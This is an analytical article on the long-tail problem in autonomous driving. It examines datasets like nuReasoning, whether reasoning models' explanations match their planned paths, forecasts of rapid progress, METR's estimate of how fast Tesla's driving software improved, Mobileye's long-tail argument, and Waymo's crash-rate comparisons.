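The self-driving company Motional released a larger collection in 2026. It contains over 20,000 events and about 105 hours, selected from 10,000 hours of human driving, according to Kannan (2026) in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *nuReasoning* that the selection began with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rating the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10, using only the front camera. People then checked the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 82% of them.

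A clip qualified only if an unusual object changed how the car was driving, for instance by making it brake, yield or change lane, so an armchair on the verge would not count. This rule suits a test of driving, but it tends to leave out hazards that the driver failed to notice. The collection will also lack hazards that Gemini overlooked.

Each clip comes with notes on where things are, why the driver acted as they did, and how risky the alternatives were. The planning score is

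no collision × on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human driver)

Each part runs from 0 to 1. A path that scores zero for collisions or for staying on the road therefore gets nothing, whatever its other qualities. A safe path with 0.9 for progress, 1 for comfort and 0.6 for similarity gets 0.27 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.77, reported as 77. These are some of the results:

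| Model | Training on nuReasoning | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | None | 50.5 |
| DiffusionDrive | Paths | 57.9 |
| AutoVLA | Paths and decisions | 59.1 |
| nuVLA | Paths | 65.0 |
| nuVLA | Paths and decisions | 70.9 |
| nuVLA | Paths and all three kinds of note | 73.1 |

The team's own model, nuVLA, scored eight points higher when trained with the notes, even though it wrote no explanations during the test. The versions compared had the same design and learned from the same clips, so this is good evidence that explanations are useful training material. However, half of the marks inside the brackets are for similarity to the human driver, and much of the gain came from that part, which rose from 55 to 62. The collision part rose only from 94.9 to 96.3.

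In the same tests, models had to predict the paths of objects over the next five seconds to within one metre on average. General models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded, and the best model trained on nuReasoning succeeded 0.2% of the time, though it correctly answered 92.5% of the multiple-choice questions about motion. A model like this might infer that a mattress will fall but be unable to predict where it will go.

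### Scoring a recording and driving in simulation

Both collections test models in an open loop. The model proposes a path for a recorded scene, software scores the path, and the other road users move as they did in the recording. In a closed loop, a simulator moves the car along the start of the path and generates what the cameras would show from the new position, and then the model plans again.

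The difference matters if the recorded driver braked for the mattress but the model swerves into the next lane. In the recording, a car in that lane carries on as before, whereas a real driver might brake. Open-loop testing also does not show how small errors build up. A path that drifts 20 cm to the left in one second may score well, but a car that repeats the error every second will be a metre off course after five seconds.

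Xu and colleagues chose open-loop testing because simulating realistic camera images takes too many resources. NVIDIA considers open-loop tests no longer enough for reasoning models, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports closed-loop results from the company's own simulator. The model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than one that planned only a path.

Results for later versions of Alpamayo are less impressive and do not show rapid improvement. Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters, scored 1.50 ± 0.13 in simulation, against 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, according to NVIDIA. The gain is smaller than the combined uncertainty. On recorded scenes, the average error of the best of six paths fell by only half a centimetre, from 0.916 to 0.911 metres. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, beat Alpamayo 2 Super on NVIDIA's driving-reasoning test, by 0.502 to 0.433.

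### Manufacturing rare cases

Developers can also create scenes that no car has recorded. A generative simulator produces new sensor data, much as an image generator produces pictures. Waymo has one, which it calls a world model. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has one called Genario and combines it with Meteor, a tool that searches for failures. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes how they work together:

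1. Meteor searches recorded driving for failures, such as an obstacle that the system did not detect.
2. It proposes a cause. In Mobileye's example, the system gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road.
3. It retrieves similar recordings to check whether the weakness is real.
4. If the weakness is real, Meteor selects recordings of it as training examples.
5. Genario creates synthetic versions with obstacles of other shapes and sizes, in other positions, light and weather.

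Mobileye looks for weaknesses that cause repeated failures, rather than preparing for freak combinations of events that are unlikely to recur. This is a sensible response to a heavy tail of rare events, but Meteor has to find the failures first. A missed obstacle does not appear in the system's own output, so finding it requires another signal, such as a human driver braking.

Mobileye gives no figures for how much this improves its cars. Lidar research offers better evidence for training on synthetic cases. Li and colleagues trained a network on artificial lumps of road, and it then flagged real chairs and buckets, though the test covered only detection.

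In Waymo's driving challenge, DiffusionLTF scored 7.72 and UniPlan, built on the same design, scored 7.78. DiffusionLTF's training data included scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, while UniPlan trained only on real recordings. The comparison is weak evidence of how simulated scenes affect driving, because the two models also trained on different real recordings.

A convincing test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with synthetic cases and one without, on real rare scenes that were in neither model's training data. The simulator's physics would also need checking. Recordings contain few falling mattresses, so a simulator trained on them may be least accurate about the rare events that developers want it to generate.

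### Delay and invented objects

A driving model needs time to write out its reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres. Huang and colleagues measured a much longer delay when they trained a version of nuVLA to write out its reasoning before planning. That version took 1,712 milliseconds, during which a car at the same speed travels 48 metres, compared with 202 milliseconds and 6 metres without the written reasoning. It also scored slightly lower, at 70.2 against 70.9.

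Producing text takes 78.5% of the computing time in a 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo model, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) proposes a faster reasoning stage, which leaves the path decoder as the main source of delay.

The nuVLA results suggest a simpler solution, which is to train the model on explanations but not have it write any while driving. NVIDIA also proposes using its largest model outside the car to train smaller models that run inside it. Either approach largely answers the objection about delay, but if the car writes no explanations, engineers have none to read after a crash.

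A language model can also mention things that are not there. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained only by imitation may invent causes and give explanations that contradict its path. NVIDIA therefore trains the model further, using rewards. A larger model grades each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference, and software checks whether the explanation matches the planned path. NVIDIA reports that this improved the graded quality of the reasoning by 45% and its consistency with the path by 37%. Because the grader is also a model, it could share some of the driving model's mistakes.

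Alpamayo 2 Super can also draw a box around each object it mentions. In NVIDIA's tests, the overlap between its boxes and the correct ones averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a general model of similar size. The boxes make invented objects easier to catch, because lidar can show whether anything is there, but they don't help when the model fails to mention a real object, such as a mattress.

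### Explanations that do not match the path

Researchers outside NVIDIA have tested whether models plan paths that match their explanations. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 rare scenes over two years, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. They compared four steering and acceleration decisions in each explanation with the planned path. All four matched in only 14% of scenes for Alpamayo 2, and in 50% for the most consistent of the ten models. In one example, the model explained that it should slow down and steer left around a partly closed lane, but its planned path went straight ahead at the same speed.

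Requiring all four decisions to match is a strict test. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of the individual decisions, and if its errors were independent, it would match all four in only about 10% of scenes (0.56^4). The low figure therefore does not mean that the explanation and the path usually have nothing in common.

The team next hid the explanation from Alpamayo 2's path decoder, and its planning score barely changed, going from 5.06 to 5.10 out of 10. When they made the explanations nonsensical, most paths remained sensible. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes a design feature that could account for both results. The decoder receives camera information directly as well as through the explanation, so it can plan a path without relying on the text.

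Alpamayo 2 still did better on these scenes than models without reasoning, the best of which scored 3.52, but AutoVLA scored only 3.13. If hiding the explanation hardly matters, Alpamayo 2's advantage probably comes from something else, such as a larger model, more driving data, or training on explanations. The nuVLA results make the last of these plausible.

One remedy is to make the car follow its written explanation. Wagner and colleagues used a simple model of how a car moves to convert the written decisions into paths. This raised the scores of eight models but lowered those of the two Alpamayo versions, the best planners, by almost 0.4 points each, because their original paths were better than their written plans. Making these two follow what they write would therefore worsen their driving, although it would make their behaviour easier to understand.

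### Can engineers repair the model?

After a failure, developers usually add similar cases to the training data. Koopman warns that this may not work, and suspects that end-to-end learning is the reason. This approach seems to produce sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but if the system learns a bad habit, developers may struggle to work out which data would remove it. He says he is speculating, and his example, the school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars, is weak support because Waymo traced at least one cause to a conflict between rules.

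The suspicion is still reasonable. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers could change the part of the software that discarded an object's previous positions, but an end-to-end network may have no separate part that handles those positions. Kannan, whose company is developing such models, also writes that some designs give developers no way to find out why they fail or how to improve them.

NVIDIA presents the model's written explanations as a way to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of path. But if the path barely depends on the explanation, engineers could retrain a model until it wrote "brake for the mattress" and still have a car that hit the mattress. They would have to test the path itself, in many versions of the scene.

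Developers can also keep some stages separate. Mobileye uses end-to-end models as components of a larger system, and Wagner and colleagues favour having a language model choose the manoeuvre and conventional software carry it out. Engineers could then test the choice of manoeuvre separately and correct the driving software without retraining the language model. But correcting a bad choice of manoeuvre would still require changing the language model, which would bring back Koopman's problem.

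## Predictions of rapid improvement against the record, 2015 to 2026

Since at least 2015, people who build self-driving cars have predicted that the cars would soon need no human driver. Most of the dates they gave passed without that happening, but some sceptics have turned out wrong too. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and had crashed much less often than human drivers do on the same streets.

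### Forecasts and what happened

In May 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, repeated a list of Elon Musk's forecasts from the website The Ringer. He added one from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, and one of his own. A reader replied with more quotations from Urmson's interviews. The table sets these forecasts beside the outcomes:

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
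|---|---|---|
| Musk: Teslas will have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | 2015 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving still needed a supervising driver in 2026 |
| Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | 2016 | Had not happened by May 2019 |
| Musk: people will be able to sleep in their Teslas in about two years | 2017 | Drivers still had to supervise in 2026 |
| Musk: a million Teslas will need no attention from the driver in 2020 | 2019 | Wrong |
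| Urmson: small driverless services within five years | 2019 | Right |
| Urmson: tens of thousands of the vehicles within five years | 2019 | Wrong; Waymo's recall of February 2024 covered 444 cars |
| Brooks: no Tesla taxis without a safety driver at the end of 2020 | 2019 | Right |
| Brooks: capable self-driving cars will probably need changes to roads, and cars that communicate with each other | 2019 | Too pessimistic for city taxis |

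Urmson also said that driverless cars would spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as the time needed for a car that can drive anywhere, while the reader thought the first city services were the milestone that mattered. Much of the disagreement about whether self-driving cars are late comes from people using different milestones. Waymo now runs a large driverless service on unmodified streets, but only in certain cities.

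Other sceptics claimed too early that they had been proved right. A column in the Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), called them "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered driverless taxis off the streets. The authorities had done so with Cruise's taxis, but Waymo's kept operating. The column also quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be imminent, but none had come by December 2026.

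In December 2021, Quiggin withdrew his forecast that self-driving cars would soon be safer than nearly all drivers, and gave three reasons for his mistake. First, he had long argued that computing was advancing while transport stood still, and he overcorrected when cars drove themselves across a desert. Second, he was approaching 75, had never liked driving, and wanted the cars to exist. Third, once he had taken a position in public, he tended to defend it tenaciously.

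These are good reasons to distrust his original confidence, but they don't show that his forecast was false. The forecast looks better now than when he withdrew it. A commenter on his post went further than he did, calling the AI of the time "a crock" that would prevent self-driving cars, but less than five years later Waymo was driving tens of millions of miles a quarter.

### How long machines take to pass people

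Musk's dates could be wrong even if the rapid-improvement argument is right, since he might simply have misjudged when machines reached basic competence. A better test is how long machines have taken to get from a beginner's level to an expert's. AI Impacts (2020) collected these times for several games, and *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates when general AI models passed different groups of people on technical and scientific tests:

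| Task | Years | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 | Beginner | Better than any person |
| Draughts | About 38 | Beginner | World champion |
| Go | Over 30 | Beginner | Better than any person |
| StarCraft | About 21 | Beginner | Strong professional |
| ImageNet labelling | 3 | Untrained person | One trained person |
| Technical and scientific tests | About 3 | Average person | Expert in the field |

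Some of these dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts the start at about 1956, when Arthur Samuel showed his program on television, and describes its data as somewhat unreliable. The end date is 1994, when the program Chinook won the title from Marion Tinsley, although it never beat him. Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer, after they had drawn all six games.

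*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) examines a strategy game in which players command armies in real time. It relies on private conversations with programmers for the date when programs could first beat a beginner. The period it measures ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional who had ranked about 13th that year. AlphaStar would compare less well with human players if it were limited to giving commands at human speed.

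In all four games, machines took at least two decades to go from beating beginners to beating experts, which contradicts the claim that the second step soon follows the first. The last two rows fit the claim much better, and the times have tended to get shorter. An optimist can therefore reasonably argue that chess and draughts took so long because computers were slow then and programs were written by hand.

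*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks on which AI passed experts between 2023 and 2026 as bounded, well specified and easy to evaluate. It finds that people keep a decisive advantage in solving genuinely novel problems, staying reliable over long tasks, knowing how far to trust their own answers, and learning from few examples. Driving past unusual objects requires all of these abilities.

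A commenter on Quiggin's post argued that much of the apparent leap in machine learning came from people finding the problems it was good at, and breaking harder problems into pieces it could handle well. If so, a list of famous successes also has a selection effect, which makes machines seem to overtake humans faster than they typically do.

Driving does not closely resemble any of these tasks. StarCraft is perhaps the nearest game, because players act in real time and cannot see everything. But a StarCraft program can practise in the same game it has to master, where losing does no harm. It also needs to win only most of its games, whereas a car that avoids 99 armchairs and hits the hundredth has failed. Labelling a single camera image is more like ImageNet, though on the road the system must also handle distance, movement and objects outside its list of classes.

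The crossing time for driving depends on what counts as a beginner. In 1987 Brooks heard the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announce that his vehicle had driven itself on an autobahn near Munich at 90 km/h. Waymo's 2025 results came 38 years later, which is about the same crossing time as for draughts. Karpathy recalls a Waymo demonstration around 2014 that took him round Palo Alto without a mistake. Counting from that ride, the crossing took about 11 years, which is shorter than for any of the games but much longer than he expected at the time.

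### The march of nines

Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He said that each nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, and that more remained.

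Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts failures tenfold, but the benefit becomes harder to notice. Out of 1,000 attempts, the second nine removes 90 failures, the third removes 9 and the fourth removes fewer than one. Someone who watches a few demonstrations can't distinguish a system with three nines from one with six, even though the last three nines take half the work of reaching six.

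The number of nines in a reliability figure depends on the unit. Human drivers in Waymo's cities complete 99.9996% of miles without an injury crash, which is five nines, and Waymo's cars complete 99.99993%, which is six. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 5.6 times lower, a difference of only about three-quarters of a nine.

The march of nines describes fast progress by most standards, though people often cite it as a reason for pessimism. If equal effort always brings a tenfold gain, the number of failures shrinks exponentially, and a company that keeps working must eventually pass any fixed human level. But it contradicts the idea that the final improvements will come quickly because the early ones did.

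### How fast Tesla's software improved

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how fast Tesla's Full Self-Driving has improved. It measures progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes successfully half the time. For Full Self-Driving, success means driving for that long without a disengagement, which is when the driver takes over or the system switches itself off.

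The data came from the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with records from two independent apps. METR dropped software versions with few miles and gave city and highway driving equal weight. It assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways to turn distances into times. A system that averages 100 miles between disengagements therefore takes 50 ÷ 30 + 50 ÷ 60 = 2.5 hours, or 150 minutes, to cover that distance. If the risk is the same in every minute, the time it has an even chance of surviving is

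time horizon = average time between failures × ln 2 = 150 × 0.693 ≈ 104 minutes

METR found that this figure doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in mathematics, science questions and programming. Driving was therefore improving exponentially, as the optimists would expect, but several times more slowly than the fields that have shaped recent expectations of AI.

A tenfold improvement, or one nine, takes 3.3 doublings, which is about five and a half years at METR's rate. Karpathy's recollection implies 1.7 to 2.5 years per nine, though he wasn't measuring the same thing. At METR's rate, a hypothetical system that needs help every 500 miles would take nearly 13 years to need it only every 100,000 miles.

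This is the best public estimate of the pace, but it is weak. Volunteers report the drives, and METR notes that they may use the system only where they know it works. If they become bolder as the software improves, the data will understate the progress. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a wrong lane or a hesitant turn. The estimate covers Tesla up to 2025. It leaves out Waymo, which METR thinks was probably far ahead, because Waymo did not publish the necessary data.

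### Mobileye's calculation for the long tail

Karpathy's rule assumes that each nine costs the same. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye argue that if a company relies on collecting more data, each nine costs enormously more than the last. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, derive this for a small artificial network that learns from one example at a time. Nine examples in ten are of a common type with two equally correct answers, of which the network sees only one, chosen at random. This stands for ordinary driving, where a driver could safely do several things but the recording shows only one. The remaining examples are rare, and each has a single correct answer. The reasoning goes as follows:

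1. Suppose a rare kind of example makes up a share p of the data. Over T training steps the network sees it about p × T times, and each time the lesson points the same way.
2. The common examples keep nudging the network in random directions. These nudges partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of T.
3. The network learns the rare kind when the lesson outgrows the noise. That requires p × T to exceed a multiple of √T, so T has to grow in proportion to 1/p². A kind that is ten times rarer takes 100 times as many steps.
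4. Let the frequency of the kth most common rare kind be proportional to k^(−b). The smaller b is, the heavier the tail.
5. The error is the share of examples that belong to kinds the network has not yet learned. Adding up the tail and combining it with step 3 gives

error ∝ T^(−(b − 1)/(2b))

With b = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.1. Halving the error then takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many training steps, and gaining one nine takes 10 billion times as many. With b = 2, the exponent is 0.25, and halving the error takes only 16 times as many steps.

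In the earlier calculation of unseen hazards, which used the same tail, halving the unseen share required 32 times as much data. The calculation assumed that one encounter with a hazard was enough to fix it. Here the network must encounter the hazard often enough to outweigh the noise, which squares the multiple to 32², or 1,024 times as much data.

The exponent applies to the number of training steps, and the formula does not include miles driven or crashes. A companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), applies it to the number of samples. Steps and samples are equivalent only if every step uses a new example. Real training reuses the same recordings, so 1,024 times as many steps may not require 1,024 times as many recordings. An object the network has not learned also does not have to cause a crash if the car detects something solid and stops.

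The result also depends on a very simple network and a noise level that real training methods try to reduce. The value of 1.25 does not come from road measurements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that it gives an exponent close to those they report for large language models, but a language model's loss is an average over all text, not the share of rare cases it gets wrong. They suspect, but do not prove, that deeper networks would do worse than their formula predicts.

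Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The companion post promotes its Meteor tool, and some of the company's rivals rely on large fleets and end-to-end learning. The argument for Meteor is still sensible on its own terms. The problem arises because common examples swamp rare ones, and an engineer who finds a rare failure can train on many versions of it to make that kind more frequent in the training data. The amount of training needed falls with the square of that frequency, so showing a rare kind ten times as often cuts the training it needs by a factor of 100.

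That may be how Karpathy's rule and Mobileye's formula can both be roughly right. The formula limits what engineers gain by collecting more of the same driving, while the equal effort that Karpathy assigns to each nine goes into finding and repairing the next weakness. The argument for rapid improvement then depends on how long engineers can keep finding and repairing weaknesses, which cannot be determined from trends in computing power.

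### Waymo's crash rates

The strongest evidence for the optimists comes from crash data. The latest peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

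Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The first three rows here follow from its published percentages and differences, and the others are its own counts:

| Crashes, to June 2026 | Waymo | People, over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
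| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| With any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury crashes with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury crashes involving only one vehicle | 2 | 72 | −97% |
| Injury crashes, one vehicle behind another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The results for pedestrians and junctions have hardly changed as mileage has grown nearly fivefold, so early luck is unlikely to explain them. Chance has more effect on the result for serious injuries, which is based on only three crashes. If the figure for human drivers is exact, those crashes are consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The range for all injuries is narrower, from about 79% to 85%.

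Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives passenger vehicles in the same counties. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ greatly even within a city. It counts every crash regardless of fault and leaves out freeways. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, partly because human drivers crash much more often in San Francisco.

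Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that the police never hear about, which makes its reduction look larger. Without that correction, the human total would be about 696 and the reduction would still be 74%. The airbag figures, which have no such correction, show a reduction of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

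Waymo produced these analyses itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and the crash reports are mandatory under a federal scheme. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than cars built between 2018 and 2021, which have better safety features than the average car, so little of the difference is due to Waymo's vehicles being newer.

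All this supports the claim that a machine can drive more safely than the average person on city streets, but it is weaker evidence that the machine keeps getting better quickly. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction at 220 million, and it was unchanged at 271 million. If the crash rate had halved over the latest 100 million miles, the overall reduction would have risen to about 85%.

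That plateau is a poor measure of the software, though. Almost half of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in many of them a human driver probably hit the Waymo car. Better recognition does little for a car that is hit from behind while stopped at a red light. The mix of cities also changed as Waymo expanded.

### Showing that fewer people die

Deaths are so rare that even these distances are barely enough. If a fleet had exactly the American death rate of 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, its chance of covering N miles without a death would be

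chance of no deaths = e^(−1.09 × N ÷ 100,000,000)

This chance must fall to 5% before anyone can claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than people. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, N must be 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles. If the fleet has one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Waymo passed 275 million miles in July 2026 and was driving more than 4 million a week. The test also requires that no deaths occur in those miles. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its results, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths to be statistically significant.

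A fleet that really is safer could also easily fail the test. With half the human death rate, it would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The way deaths are counted also puts the fleet at a disadvantage. The national rate counts a death in a two-car collision once and includes the miles of both cars, while a fleet has to count every death in any crash it is involved in against its own miles alone. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is not a fair standard for city taxis, and Waymo advises against using a national average.

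The software also keeps changing, so miles driven by an older version are only indirect evidence about the current one. Waymo's cars, for example, began driving past stopped school buses more often after a single release in August 2025. If a company had to restart its mileage count with each release, it would never finish.

### Fewer crashes without better recognition

In single-vehicle crashes, constant attention can easily be mistaken for better recognition. Waymo had 2 such crashes with injuries where human drivers would have had 72. Collisions with solid objects usually fall into this group, but people often leave the road because they are speeding or falling asleep, and they could usually have recognised the object they hit.

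Waymo has a better standard for comparing machine and human vision, a model called NIEON that represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. Waymo uses it to assess how well its software avoids collisions. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers from road data, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. The public figures therefore compare the cars with all human drivers, including impaired and distracted ones, which is the right comparison for public health but not for vision.

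Lidar and radar also reduce crashes, mainly by helping cars detect objects rather than recognise them. Someone who defines human vision as the ability to notice hazards could fairly say that these sensors surpass it, but human drivers could also detect more hazards if their cars had the same sensors and warned them.

Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same districts, so easy streets cannot explain the whole reduction. But the restricted service area does limit how widely the result applies. None of Waymo's cities has much snow, and the figures leave out freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. The company can also suspend its service when streets flood, as it did in Georgia and Texas, while some people keep driving.

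Averages can also hide a consistent failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road facing the traffic. A car that failed every time it met this situation would have almost the same average distance between failures, because the situation is so rare. They argue that a car should be safe in each kind of scene as well as on average.

### Help from people outside the car

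Remote assistance matters most for unusual objects, because they are the most likely to trigger a request for help. Waymo says the remote worker provides context while the car drives itself. The company says this arrangement has helped its service grow safely, and that an independent audit found the programme in line with industry best practice.

Karpathy suspects that people are more involved in operating self-driving cars than passengers think. In the 2025 interview he suggested that the companies had only moved the driver out of sight, though he admitted that he knew nothing specific about Waymo's system. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) expects the rate of human intervention, which Waymo's safety figures don't include, to be the key measure of whether self-driving cars succeed or companies abandon them by 2036.

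The rate at which cars ask people for help would help to test the rapid-improvement argument, because crash statistics don't separate the objects a car recognised itself from those a person identified for it. If cars asked for help once every 1,000 miles in 2024 and once every 20,000 in 2026, their own judgement would have improved a great deal, even if the crash rate hadn't changed. A constant rate would suggest that people were still handling the difficult cases. A falling rate would also need checking, because cars might ask less often if they had become overconfident.

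This help also has limits. The car has to detect when its software is uncertain, have somewhere safe to wait, and keep a working connection. The person then needs a clear enough view to give a useful answer. A taxi that stops in front of a sofa in a side street can meet these requirements, but a car approaching the same sofa at 100 km/h has only a few seconds. The car also won't request help if its software has labelled the sofa "road" with 99% confidence.

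### How often people hit debris

Human drivers set a high standard for avoiding debris, at least by the number of crashes. The AAA Foundation puts debris-related crashes in the United States at more than 50,000 a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That is roughly one such crash per 64 million miles, and one death per 26 billion. The true number of collisions with debris must be much higher, because most crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police, and a driver who runs over a cardboard box has nothing to report. The count also includes crashes in which debris was only a factor, so some drivers presumably swerved round an object and hit something else.

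At that rate, human drivers covering the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026 would have had about four reported debris crashes. The expected number on city streets is probably lower, since loads are more likely to fall off vehicles at high speed. Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains can't be compared with that figure, because companies must report any contact that causes damage, however slight. With only about four crashes expected, a fleet that was twice as good or twice as bad as people at avoiding debris could also easily have a similar count.

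The overall crash rate is even less informative about unusual objects. Debris plays a part in about 8 of every 1,000 crashes that the police record. Imagine a self-driving car that has ten times as many debris crashes as people and 82% fewer of every other kind:

0.18 × 992 + 10 × 8 ≈ 259 crashes, where people would have 1,000

The car would be far worse than people at coping with a mattress in the lane, and would still crash 74% less often.
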